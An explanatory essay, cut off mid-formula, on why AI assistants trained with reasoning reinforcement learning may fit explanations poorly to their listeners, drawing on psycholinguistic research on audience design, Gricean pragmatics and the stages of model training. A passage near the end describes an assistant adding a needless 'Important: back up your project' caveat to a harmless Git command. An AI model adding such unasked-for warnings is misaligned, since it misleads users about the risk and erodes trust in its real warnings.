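# Why reasoning-trained AI assistants misjudge how much to explain

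## What does it mean to fit an explanation to its listener, and how are assistants trained?

A good explanation depends on who will read it. People adjust their explanations to the listener all the time, mostly without noticing, and psycholinguists call this audience design. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are less reliable at it. They explain things the user already knows, stretch a one-line answer into paragraphs, or write so densely that the user can't follow. Many of them have gone through reasoning training, a stage that rewards a model for solving problems whose answers a program can check. This stage may have made them worse at explaining, but the evidence is mixed.

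Take a question that programmers ask constantly: how do I undo my last commit? Git is a program that keeps the history of a project's files, and a commit is one saved step in that history. An expert who has forgotten the syntax needs one line:

`git reset --soft HEAD~1`

A beginner needs more:

> `git reset --soft HEAD~1` removes the last saved step from the history but leaves your files as they are, so you lose no work and can fix the mistake and commit again. You may see the same command with `--hard` instead of `--soft`, which isn't safe here because it also throws away changes to your files.

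Git's documentation gives the soft reset as the fix for this case, an incomplete commit or a misspelled message. The warning about `--hard` is useful too. In June 2011, a user wrote to the Git mailing list after running the hard version and losing work. One developer replied that the user had screwed up, but another answered "here we screwed up" and asked how the interface or the documentation could prevent a repeat.

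It is easy to write an answer that suits neither the expert nor the beginner. Such an answer might explain that Git is a version control system, describe three kinds of reset and two other ways of undoing things, give the pros and cons of each, and conclude that the best choice depends on the situation. Even if all of it is true, the expert has to search it for the one flag they forgot, and the beginner still doesn't know what to type.

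### Common ground and the maxim of quantity

Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, argued that speakers design each utterance for particular listeners, and that listeners rely on this to work out what the speaker means. The design depends on common ground, which is what speaker and listener both know and know that they share. An experiment that Clark and Murphy describe shows why they must also know that they share it. A researcher showed Stanford students a photograph of Ronald Reagan, then president, next to his much less famous budget director, David Stockman. When the researcher asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", students named Reagan. When he asked whether they had any idea at all who this man was, all but two of 20 took him to mean Stockman. The students could tell which man he meant because they and the researcher, though strangers, could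 each expect the other to assume that Reagan's face was the one everybody knew.

Speakers can't directly observe what a listener knows, so they estimate common ground from indirect evidence. Clark and Murphy list three sources: the communities both people belong to (two Parisians can take for granted what every Parisian knows), what they have seen or done together, and what either has already said in the conversation.

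An assistant usually has only the conversation so far, including clues in the user's wording, to judge what the user already knows. Someone who asks how to move HEAD back by one without touching the index has shown that they don't need to be told what a commit is. Someone who asks how to undo the last commit has shown very little, because a beginner and an expert might well type the same words. The assistant then has to guess, ask, or put the command before the explanation so that an expert can stop reading. So some of the mismatch between explanation and listener comes from missing information about the listener, and would remain under any kind of training.

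Common ground concerns what the listener knows. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) addressed how much to add to it with his maxim of quantity, which has two submaxims. The speaker should be as informative as the current purpose of the exchange requires, but no more informative than that. Grice compared this to two people mending a car, where if one needs four screws, the other should hand over four, not two or six.

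Grice had doubts about the second submaxim. Saying too much might not breach cooperation and might be "merely a waste of time", though he noted that extra information can confuse by raising side issues and can mislead a hearer who assumes the speaker had a reason for including it. He also suspected that a separate maxim, "Be relevant", already ruled out saying too much. He put brevity under a different heading, manner, which covers how a speaker says something rather than what they say. There he told speakers to avoid obscurity and "unnecessary prolixity".

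### Too long, too short, too dense

"Too long" can therefore mean three different things.

- The answer contains more facts than the purpose requires. The user wanted to undo one commit and got five methods.
- The answer spends more words than its facts need. It restates the question, announces what is coming, and gives the command twice.
- The answer contains facts that the listener already has. The sentence explaining what a commit is belongs in the beginner's answer and is dead weight in the expert's.

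These faults need different repairs. An editor who has never met the user can cut a restated question and, given the purpose, can usually cut surplus methods too. Cutting what the listener already knows takes some knowledge of the listener. This affects what a test can measure. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) counts how many characters an assistant's answer runs past a minimal sufficient one, meaning the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient for "a typical user". That is a sensible way to catch surplus facts and words, but because it assumes one typical user for every question, it can't detect an assistant that gives beginners and experts the same answer. Here, "verbosity" will mean length beyond what this listener needs for this purpose, rather than total length.

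An answer can also be too brief. It may omit a step, as when the expert's one-liner, sent to a beginner, leaves out what happens to the files. Or it may include every step but pack them too tightly, as in "soft-reset to parent, index-preserving". Information density is the amount of content per word, so even a short text can be too dense. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026; this is Thomas Clark, not the Herbert Clark of 1982) lists habits that plausibly raise density, such as dropping an optional "that", stacking nouns as in "reader-patience budget", and turning a noun into a verb as in "calendar it". These habits tend to save words, and psycholinguistic research links them to harder reading.

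"Write less for experts and more for beginners" isn't a safe rule, because an explanation's length doesn't determine its density. Designers of adaptive assistants also disagree about the rule. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) holds that novices need short answers in plain words, because complex information easily overwhelms them. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) instructs its assistant to give novices more detail and step-by-step directions. Both papers recommend succinct answers for experts and avoiding jargon with beginners, so they disagree only about how long a beginner's answer should be.

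A small user study suggests why there is no single way to fit an explanation to its listener. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had 16 people, mostly researchers, explore unfamiliar scientific topics with a chat assistant that had a slider for complexity. When participants moved the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted less text. They also point out that simpler text can be longer if the writer keeps the same information and spells it out, so a beginner may need fewer ideas but more words for each. With an ordinary chat interface without the slider, 13 of the 16 found the answers inconsistent, sometimes with too much information or jargon and sometimes with too little. The participants came from academic settings and were reading about science, so these proportions may not hold for other users.

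### Who judges the output at each stage of training

Developers train an assistant in stages, and what judges its output changes from stage to stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this unusually well, because the Allen Institute for AI released the training data and the intermediate versions of the models along with the finished ones. Commercial developers tend to disclose less. In its public summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) says that it followed pretraining with "substantial post-training" to make the model an effective assistant, but doesn't list the steps.

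In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. A prediction is good if it matches the token that came next, and nobody checks whether a reader would have understood. Still, people wrote most of this text for other people, and textbooks, for example, spell out things that experts leave out of their forum posts. A model that imitates this text should therefore pick up a good deal of audience design.

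Developers then usually fine-tune the model on example answers, which it learns to imitate in much the same way. Other AI models wrote most of the examples for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before it answers.

Preference training comes next. In its classic form, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. They can't rate every answer that the model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

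$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

so equal scores mean even odds, and a large lead means near certainty. The assistant then learns to write answers that score highly. The reward model is the immediate judge, and the raters stand behind it.

This stage comes closest to letting a listener influence the training, but the rater is not necessarily the listener. Someone comparing two answers to a stranger's question about Git may not know whether the stranger is a beginner, and may favour qualities the stranger didn't want, possibly including length.

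Some developers rely even less on listeners' judgments. At this stage, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. For Olmo 3 Think, nobody compared the two answers in a pair. The answer labeled better came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the one labeled worse from a model with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model reasons better. This is a reasonable way to teach reasoning, but it has little to do with what a reader would prefer.

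Finally, reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards final answers that a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In Olmo 3, a mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, and code is rewarded for passing test cases. These checks don't measure whether a beginner could follow the explanation. However, about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts in this stage of Olmo 3 Think were general chat, where another language model graded the quality of the answer.

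Models trained this way produce a reasoning trace, which is the working text before the answer, and a final answer addressed to the user. During training, the attempts of the Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. A long trace takes time and money to produce, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a long answer. Borisov and colleagues exclude traces from their count wherever the provider reports them separately. On that count, GPT-5.2 exceeded the minimal answer by about 87 characters with reasoning off and about 90 with it on, a difference well within the margin of error. Complaints that reasoning models ramble need to specify whether they mean the trace or the answer, because only the final answer matters for how well an explanation fits its listener.

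### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that reasoning training makes an assistant's final answers fit their listeners less well. Clark and colleagues argue that rewarding only correctness removes the pressure to be understood, which is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously. They also note that training on human feedback has tended to reward longer outputs. If both claims are right, the two kinds of training push answers in different directions, and padded answers and overly dense ones may have different causes.

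A fair test would compare one model just before and just after reasoning training. Both versions would answer the same questions, once with clues that the listener is a beginner and once with clues that the listener is an expert. Graders would then count the steps each answer omitted and the facts it included that the listener already knew. The hypothesis gains support if reasoning training either increases those errors or makes the answers for beginners and experts more alike, and a similar amount of other training doesn't. It loses support if the errors were already there after preference training and reasoning training doesn't change them, or if the answers fit their listeners better afterward. A change in average length isn't evidence either way, because an assistant that halves all its answers may help experts while leaving beginners unable to follow.

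The models for such a test exist. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies a different question, but it follows open models through their released checkpoints. One of them, OLMo 2 7B, has a checkpoint saved after preference training and another saved after the final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Comparing these two is nearly the test required. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before preference training, so testing it could show whether the order matters.

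Comparing Olmo 3 Think with its conversational sibling, Olmo 3 Instruct, is a poor way to isolate the effect of reasoning training. The two differ in their example answers and preference pairs, and Ettinger and colleagues tuned Instruct towards concise replies. Instruct also had reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with more prompts (about 172,000) than Think. Clark and colleagues report that several hard-to-read features grow more common from the Olmo base model to Instruct to Think. The hypothesis would predict this pattern, but the pattern can't single out reasoning training as the cause. It also concerns how hard the text is to read in general, not whether it suits the person who asked.

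## How well do people judge how much to say?

People are good at judging how much to say when the listener can respond, and less good when they are in a hurry or have to guess what the listener knows. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on reference, in which a speaker must get a listener to pick out one thing among several. Referring is simpler than explaining, but experimenters can count the speaker's words and check whether the listener picked the right thing.

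### Experts and novices

Isaacs and Clark (1987) asked pairs of people to arrange pictures of New York landmarks by talking about them. New Yorkers could use a name such as "Citicorp Building" with a partner who knew the city, but they gave longer descriptions to a partner who didn't, calling the same tower "the building with the slanted roof". The example comes from *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs* (Ryskin, Gawel and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the task with language models.

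The partners in the original experiment worked out almost immediately how much the other person knew. Experts also taught novices some of the names, which made later references more efficient. A speaker can teach a name by giving it with a description, as in "the Citicorp Building, the one with the slanted roof". An expert can stop listening after the name, and a novice still gets the description. An assistant can similarly put the Git command before the explanation.

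Speakers adjust how much they say even when they can only guess what the listener knows. In *Adjustment of speaker's referential expressions to an addressee's likely knowledge*, participants presented film characters to a partner, who had to identify them and put them in order. Nobody had established beforehand which characters the partner knew. Speakers gave more information about characters the partner probably didn't know, especially about their appearance. Because they were uncertain what the partner knew, they mostly combined these descriptions with facts about the film.

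### What the listener's replies do

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) showed how much of the adjustment depends on the listener. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat with an opaque screen between them. Both students in a pair had the same 12 tangrams, abstract figures each made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the figures in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put the second set in that order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times with the same figures, in a new order each time.

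Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. One director started with a sentence about a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended with "the ice skater". The shorter descriptions worked, since the pairs made errors only 2% of the time.

Practice alone doesn't explain why the descriptions got shorter. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite Krauss and Weinheimer (1964), who found that people shorten their descriptions of a figure when they refer to it repeatedly, but only if the listener can speak in return. Within each round, directors also said less partly because fewer figures remained to choose from. Descriptions shrank by 4.6 words with each position filled in the first round, but by only 0.4 in the sixth, although the number of remaining figures fell just as fast. By then the partners had agreed on a short name for each figure, which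 worked however many figures were left.

The agreement came from the matchers' replies. In the first round, matchers asked for more description on 36% of placements, sometimes with only a doubtful "um" or by repeating the director's words as a question. In the second round they did so on 12%, and from the fourth on they hardly needed to. Directors also invited replies by giving half a description and waiting for an "okay" before giving the rest. A director who works like this can start with a plausible description and add to it when the matcher hesitates, without having to predict exactly how much the matcher needs.

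A speaker can also learn from a reply what kind of repair to make. Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, give the example of someone who says "Jessica's going to help". If the listener asks "Who is Jessica?", the speaker has wrongly assumed that the listener knows her, and should explain who she is. If the listener asks "Which Jessica do you mean?", the listener knows her but couldn't identify her from the first name alone, and adding a surname will fix it. Horton and Gerrig treat these as failures of two separate processes. The first is judging what the listener knows, and the second is choosing words to suit that judgment.

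In Schober and Clark's (1989) version of the tangram task, a silent overhearer also tried to arrange the figures by listening to the director and matcher. Overhearers heard the same descriptions as matchers but had significantly more difficulty. Descriptions that were long enough for a matcher, who could interrupt, were not always long enough for an overhearer.

### Where speakers misjudge

Speakers adjust less well to their listeners when they have to hurry. Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, tested this with objects that only the speaker could see. Suppose the speaker must describe the larger of two triangles. If the listener can see both, "the big triangle" is a good description. If the listener can see only the larger one, "big" doesn't help and could confuse them. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Common Ground*, a set of teaching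 pages, speakers with unlimited time mentioned size only when the listener could see both triangles. Under time pressure, speakers no longer adjusted their descriptions to what the listener could see.

Trying harder doesn't necessarily help. The same pages describe an experiment in which Wardlow Lane and Liersch (2012) offered speakers points or cash for keeping the hidden object secret. The reward made speakers more likely to give the secret away by saying "big".

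People find it hard to ignore what they know, so they tend to assume that others know it too. This is called the curse of knowledge. Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly found that speakers also systematically overestimate how well they get their meaning across, even when they know their words are ambiguous, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper. Overhearers who knew what the speaker meant didn't make this error, so knowing the intended meaning can't be the whole cause. Trying to convey it also seems to make speakers overconfident.

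Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus (2016), in *What's in a Name?*, argue that without other evidence, speakers are sensible to start by assuming that a partner knows what they know. People mostly talk to others who are fairly similar to themselves, and this is especially true of college students in experiments. On this view, the assumption does harm only if the speaker keeps it after the partner turns out to be different, or has no chance to discover the difference.

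People may be more likely to assume that someone knows what they know when the two share a lot of knowledge. Wu and Keysar (2007) taught pairs of participants invented names for 24 unfamiliar shapes. Some pairs learned 18 of the names together and others only 6, and the speaker then learned the remaining names alone. Afterward, the speaker told the partner which of three shapes to choose. Speakers used names much more for shapes whose names both had learned. But speakers who shared 18 names also used more of the names their partner had never learned than speakers who shared 6 did. Wu and Keysar concluded that speakers estimate how much knowledge they share overall instead of keeping track of each item, and that speakers who share most of what they know talk as if they shared all of it.

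This evidence makes speakers look more careless than they were, because only the names they used were counted, not the rest of each phrase. Heller, Gorman and Tanenhaus replicated the basic result, then looked at the complete phrases. When speakers used a name their partner didn't know, they nearly always followed it with a description, so the partner could still find the shape.

Gorman, Gegg-Harrison and colleagues (2011), in *Memory Representations Supporting Speakers' Choice of Referring Expression*, then ran a similar task with 30 pairs of acquaintances and 24 cartoon monsters and robots. Speakers rarely used a bare name for a creature whose name they had learned alone. In a test afterward, they could say with 97% accuracy which names they had learned with their partner. People can evidently remember which individual names they learned with a partner, at least for two dozen names learned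 within the hour.

### Are extra words a mistake?

*Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* (Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira, 2006) tested both halves of Grice's maxim, that speakers should say enough and that they should not say more than necessary. Ten students told a partner how to move objects on a table. When there was only one apple, "put the apple in the box" was enough, even if the apple was on a towel. When there were two, the speaker had to say which one to move, and speakers did so on 98% of those trials. But on 30% of the trials with a single apple, they added an unnecessary detail such as "on the towel".

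Listeners didn't mind the extra words much. When 22 other students rated instructions from 1 to 5, they gave "put the apple in the box" 4.91 on average and "put the apple on the towel in the box" 4.3. In a follow-up, the scores were 4.64 and 4.21, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that listeners judge the longer instruction to be no worse. That goes a little too far, because the shorter instruction scored higher both times.

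Eye movements revealed a drawback of the longer instructions that mostly did not appear in the ratings. In a third experiment, a camera tracked where 20 students looked as they followed the instructions. When students heard "put the apple on the towel in the box", they glanced at an empty towel nearby, as if the apple were to go there. They looked at the box about 300 milliseconds later than students who heard the short version, though they almost always made the right move in the end. The delay may come from ambiguity rather than extra length, because "on the towel" sounds like a destination until the sentence continues.

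Other redundant words seem to help. Deutsch and Pechmann (1982) had people choose an object as a present for someone, and on more than a quarter of trials the speaker included an unnecessary detail, such as "the red apple" when there was only one apple. They argued that such details made the listener's search more efficient. Rubio-Fernández (2016) developed this argument for colour words. Colour is easy to spot, so a listener who hears "the red" can start looking at red things before hearing the noun. The benefit should be smaller in Spanish, where the colour usually comes after the noun, and Spanish speakers do use fewer redundant colour words than English speakers. Experiments comparing colour and number words favour this explanation over the possibility that English speakers just use more adjectives. If that were the reason, English speakers should also use more redundant number words,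 which come before the noun in both languages.

Degen and colleagues (2020) give a more general reason. Words don't pick things out perfectly, so a second word can make a listener more certain even if the first would be enough in principle. This helps explain why speakers mention colour more readily than size, and why they are especially likely to mention the colour of a blue banana, which a listener might not recognise as a banana straight away.

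These results are consistent if extra words are judged by whether they help the listener with the task. A colour word that speeds up the search and a phrase that sends the listener's eyes to the wrong towel are both redundant in Grice's sense, but only the colour word helps. The same should hold for explanations, where an extra sentence may be worth including if it lets a beginner confirm they have the right command. Counting every word beyond the logical minimum as verbosity will therefore overstate how verbose an answer is.

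### Do speakers model the listener's mind?

Psycholinguists agree that speakers adjust to listeners and sometimes fail to, but they disagree about how speakers adjust. Clark and Marshall (1978) proposed that people keep a "reference diary", a mental record of who was present at which event, and consult it to decide what a listener knows. People sometimes seem to do this. In a recorded phone call, a speaker mentions a friend who is a Marine pilot and adds, "I'm trying to think if you had ever met this guy."

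Horton and Gerrig think that such moments are the exception. Suppose that five friends are talking and Beth announces that she is quitting her job. To keep a proper diary, each friend would have to record that all the others heard and understood the news, and do the same for every other remark that evening. Horton and Gerrig doubt that anyone does this. They argue that people rely mostly on ordinary memory. When you talk to Alan, you remember that he looked shocked, so you assume he knows. You may have no such memory of Claire, who was sitting there quietly, and tell her the news again. Their account explains mistakes like this as well as the successes, as an account of audience design should.

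Several findings suggest that memory plays a large role. According to the University of Edinburgh pages, Horton (2007) found that speakers more easily retrieve information they associate with a particular partner when they are with that partner. Horton and Spieler (2007) found that younger adults gave shorter descriptions to a familiar partner than to an unfamiliar one. Older adults did not, perhaps because they had more trouble retrieving what they shared with each partner. *Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia: Adaptation in Gesture but Not Speech* reports that people with severe memory impairment adapted their gestures to the listener but not their speech. Choosing how much to say therefore probably depends on memory, though the gestures suggest that these people keep some sensitivity to the listener.

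Horton and Keysar offer another alternative to the diary. In their account, speakers first plan what to say without considering the listener, then check the plan and correct it if they have time. This explains why hurried speakers mention size whether or not the listener can see both objects. But speakers might instead consider the listener from the start and need time to do so, in which case hurrying would interfere with that too. The experiment therefore shows that adjusting takes effort, but not when in planning that effort occurs.

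However, speakers don't rely only on memory of shared experience. Gorman and colleagues also tested speakers who had learned every name without their partner and were only told which names the partner had also learned. These speakers made more mistakes than speakers who had learned the names alongside their partner, but they were still much more likely to use a bare name when the partner knew it than when the partner didn't. They can't have done this by remembering the partner in the room. In the film-character experiment, speakers who did better on a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and know, also added more information about characters that the partner probably didn't know. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if speakers were inferring what the listener knows.

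Speakers probably rely on a mixture of memory and reasoning about the listener. Brown-Schmidt and Hanna, whose review Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus recommend, treat common ground as one of several influences on what people say, which can act from the earliest moments if the evidence for it is strong enough. Shared experience gives strong evidence and takes little thought to use, while being told about a partner gives weaker evidence and takes more thought. The memory account is more encouraging for the design of assistants because it implies that a speaker can do much of audience design well without reasoning about the listener's mind at every turn.

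### The conditions for success

Speaking takes effort, which gives people a reason to stop. The review *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies* describes the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that partners try to minimise their combined effort, not just their own. A speaker may therefore spend longer planning a sentence to make it easier to understand. Rambling wastes both people's time, and so does an abbreviation that the listener has to ask about. The effort of speaking is only useful up to a point, since a speaker with no time to spare stops considering the listener. Ryskin and colleagues note that it is unclear whether language models are under any comparable pressure to be brief.

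The listener also has to be able to react while the speaker can still adjust. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs contrast conversation with what they call the literary model, in which speakers refer to things as if writing for distant readers. A writer has to choose a description without hearing the reader say "uh-huh" halfway through, though having more time to plan and revise partly makes up for this. An assistant that delivers a complete answer before the user can respond is in the writer's position, even though the exchange looks like a conversation. The user can ask a follow-up question only after reading the whole answer or giving up on it.

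Finally, people can say less to a partner with whom they share a history. People retelling a story use fewer words if the listener has seen the same video clip, and they mention fewer events if they have told that listener the story before. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair who needed 54 words for a tangram figure in the first round, 11 in the third and 4 in the sixth. People describing the figures could keep using such short references with a new partner only if that partner had taken part in the earlier conversation. Children aged 8 to 10 make similar distinctions. In an experiment by Branigan and colleagues, summarised in the editorial *Models of Reference*, children varied the length of their descriptions according to whether their partner had seen the object and heard its earlier description, had only heard the description, or was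 new to the game.

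## What does a listener infer from too many or too few words?

Listeners draw conclusions from how much a speaker says. A very short reply can suggest that the speaker is holding something back, and a long one can suggest that the matter is more complicated than it looked. An answer of the wrong length can therefore mislead the listener as well as waste their time, even if every sentence in it is true.

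### Saying too little, saying too much

Grice called this kind of meaning conversational implicature. In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil, Mr. X, who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that X's command of English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The reader assumes that the teacher knows X's work, knows that the reader wants to hear about it, and is willing to cooperate, since he needn't have written at all. The reader therefore infers that the teacher thinks X is no good at philosophy but is reluctant to write it.

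Too few words can suggest ignorance rather than reluctance. In another of Grice's examples, two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." That is less than the question called for, but the obvious explanation is that the speaker doesn't know the town. The inference depends on what the listener already believes about the speaker. If an assistant that seems to know everything about Git gives a beginner only the one-line command, the beginner may well conclude that there is nothing to be careful of.

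Grice gives an example of saying too much. A wants to know whether something is true, and B says that it is, adds that it is certain, and lists the evidence. If A thinks B is just rambling, A may doubt that B is as sure as he claims. If A thinks B is doing it on purpose, A will take B to be hinting that the matter is controversial. Either way, the extra evidence leaves A less confident, and an assistant that defends a simple fact at length runs the same risk.

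Strictly, only the deliberate version is an implicature, because Grice requires the speaker to expect that the listener can work out the hint. It is hard to say whether an assistant intends anything by the length of its answer, but the user may draw the wrong conclusion either way.

### How much is enough?

The linguist Laurence Horn replaced most of Grice's maxims with two opposing principles. The Q principle is to say as much as you can, and the R principle is to say no more than you must. Each applies only as far as the other allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each. If someone says "He entered a house", Q leads us to assume it wasn't his own house, because otherwise the speaker would have said so. If someone says "He broke a finger", R leads us to assume it was his own finger, because the speaker can leave the obvious unsaid.

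Critics reply that the two principles don't determine which one wins. The reasoning that makes "a house" mean somebody else's house should also make "a finger" mean somebody else's finger. Stephen Levinson tried to fix this by ranking Q above R, and Yan Huang by ranking R above Q in general. Each ranking has trouble with the examples that suit the other. Horn's principles describe the two pressures on anyone writing an explanation quite well, but they don't determine where the pressures balance, which the writer needs to know.

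Horn also noticed that people use short, ordinary phrases for ordinary situations and longer ones for unusual situations. "She stopped the machine" suggests that she pressed the switch, while "She got the machine to stop" suggests that she had to do something else. In Grice's example, a reviewer writes that Miss X "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of "Home Sweet Home", and readers will assume that the reviewer avoided the word "sang" for a reason. The pattern has exceptions. The philosopher Wayne Davis notes that "adult female horse" is longer than "mare" but doesn't suggest anything odd about the horse.

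Relevance theory replaces the maxims with a balance between what the listener gains from an utterance and the effort of processing it. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) defines a positive cognitive effect as a worthwhile change in how someone represents the world, such as a true conclusion they couldn't have drawn before. Other things being equal, an utterance is more relevant when it has more of these effects and takes less effort to process.

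They imagine that Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, calls her host to ask what is for dinner. The host could truthfully tell her any of three things:

- We are serving meat.
- We are serving chicken.
- Either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46.

"Chicken" is better than "meat" because Mary learns more from it for about the same effort. It is also better than the last sentence, from which she learns exactly as much but only after doing arithmetic. Much of the padding in assistants' answers likewise adds effort without adding information. For example, a user learns nothing from a restated question but still has to read it.

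These comparisons are easy because effect or effort is about equal on both sides. Explanations are usually harder to compare, since the longer one tells the listener more but also takes more effort to process. Wilson and Sperber give no way to weigh effect against effort. They say that relevance is a matter of comparison rather than measurement, and that clear comparisons are possible only in some cases. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia see this as a serious weakness, because mental effort has no unit. Another objection is that, by the theory's definitions, things the listener already knows have no new implications, so saying them should never be worthwhile. Yet someone walking with a friend through torrential rain might well remark that it is raining really hard.

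Wilson and Sperber add that people draw stronger conclusions from something they are shown deliberately. If you happen to notice that my glass is empty, you may conclude that I might like a drink. If I wave the glass at you, you can conclude that I would like one, because I have led you to expect something worth your attention.

### Stating the obvious

If listeners expect every remark to be worth their attention, they have to work out why a speaker would tell them something they already know. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, tested how people do this. They wrote 24 short stories about everyday activities. In one, John comes home with groceries, and his roommate Susan tells another roommate: "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Readers already assume that shoppers pay. Participants then rated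 how often John usually pays when he goes shopping, using a slider from "never" to "always". Other participants rated the same story without Susan's remark, which gave a baseline.

Being told that John paid made people think that he often doesn't. The three experiments, with 700 people in each, differed only in how Susan made the remark. Across the stories, the remark lowered the average rating from 85.8 to 72.4 out of 100 when it ended in an exclamation mark, and from 84.7 to 73.8 when she said "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier". When it ended in a full stop, the rating fell only from 85.6 to 80.3, a significantly smaller drop.

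Two controls support this reading. Some versions of the story began by explaining that John is usually broke and doesn't usually pay, so the remark was informative. In the first experiment, it hardly changed the rating in those versions (48 before, 45.7 after). Ratings also didn't fall when Susan mentioned something that shoppers only sometimes do, such as getting apples. The most predictable acts generally produced the largest drops.

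Kravtchenko and Demberg suggest that readers would rather change their minds about John than conclude that Susan said something pointless. In an earlier study by Degen, Tessler and Goodman, participants who read that some of the marbles thrown into a pool had sunk often went as far as deciding that physics must work differently there. The weaker effect of the full stop fits Wilson and Sperber's point about the glass. Without a sign that Susan meant to draw attention to the payment, readers could suppose she was thinking aloud or leading up to something else.

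Even after the exclamation mark, the average rating was 72, so most readers presumably still thought that John usually pays. The average also doesn't show whether a few readers changed their minds completely or many changed them slightly. As *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?* points out, participants in the rating studies were never asked what they had inferred. The studies' conclusions depend on the assumption that a lower rating meant the reader had noticed the redundancy and explained it away.

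The listeners in Engelhardt and colleagues' study hardly minded an unnecessary "on the towel". A detail about an object in plain sight has an obvious purpose, because it might help someone find the object. "He paid the cashier" has no obvious purpose unless there is something unusual about John.

Needless caveats probably work the same way. Suppose an assistant gives a beginner the soft reset, which leaves their files unchanged, and adds, "Important: back up your project before running this command." A beginner who assumes the warning has a point will conclude that the command can destroy files. An expert may wonder whether they have misremembered what it does. The word "Important" has the same role as Susan's exclamation mark. Kravtchenko and Demberg didn't test this kind of case. Their participants read about other people's everyday habits and weren't asking for advice. A beginner may also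 have no expectations about the command for the caveat to violate, in which case they will simply believe it.

Users might also get used to caveats. Kravtchenko and Demberg suggest that listeners may attribute redundancy to a particular speaker's way of talking. Someone who has seen the same warning under 50 harmless commands could reasonably treat it as a habit of the assistant and stop inferring anything from it. That would prevent the false alarm, but they might then skip the real warning about `--hard`. A warning that gives its reason, in this case that `--hard` discards changes to your files, leaves the reader less to guess.

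### A model with numbers

The theories so far predict which way too many or too few words will shift a listener's inferences, but not how far, or how long an answer should be. The Rational Speech Act model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, provides a way to calculate both. It treats speaker and listener as reasoning about each other, and *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes it in three layers.

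The first layer is a literal listener, $L_0$, who takes words at face value. On hearing an utterance $u$, this listener rules out every meaning $s$ that would make it false and otherwise keeps their prior beliefs $P(s)$:

$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto P(s) \times T(u, s)$$

where $T(u,s)$ is 1 if $u$ is true of $s$ and 0 if it isn't.

The second layer is a speaker, $S_1$, who wants this listener to arrive at the right meaning without spending too much on words. An utterance's utility is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the intended meaning, minus the cost of the utterance, $C(u)$:

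$$U(u; s) = \ln L_0(s \mid u) - C(u), \qquad S_1(u \mid s) \propto e^{\alpha U(u; s)}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how reliably the speaker picks the best option. In the version without costs described in *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021), a speaker with $\alpha = 0$ chooses at random among true utterances, while one with a very large $\alpha$ always chooses the utterance with the highest utility.

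The third layer is a pragmatic listener, $L_1$, who asks what this speaker would have said in each case and works backward:

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s) \times S_1(u \mid s)$$

*A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) shows why the third layer is useful with an example of three faces. One has only a mustache, one has glasses and a mustache, and one has a hat and glasses. The speaker says "glasses". The literal listener assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two faces with glasses. The pragmatic listener favors the face with glasses and a mustache, because a speaker who meant the face with the hat could have said "hat", which fits no other face.

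Suppose the model puts no penalty on words and $\alpha = 1$. A speaker who means the face with the hat says "glasses" 1/3 of the time, and one who means the face with glasses and a mustache says it 1/2 of the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" therefore gives the face with the mustache a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 0.6. This small implicature arises from something the speaker didn't say.

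### The Citicorp building again

The second layer can also show when a speaker should adjust to the listener. Let each word cost $c$, and let $L$ be the probability that this particular listener understands:

$$U = \ln L(\text{meaning} \mid \text{utterance}) - c \times \text{words}$$

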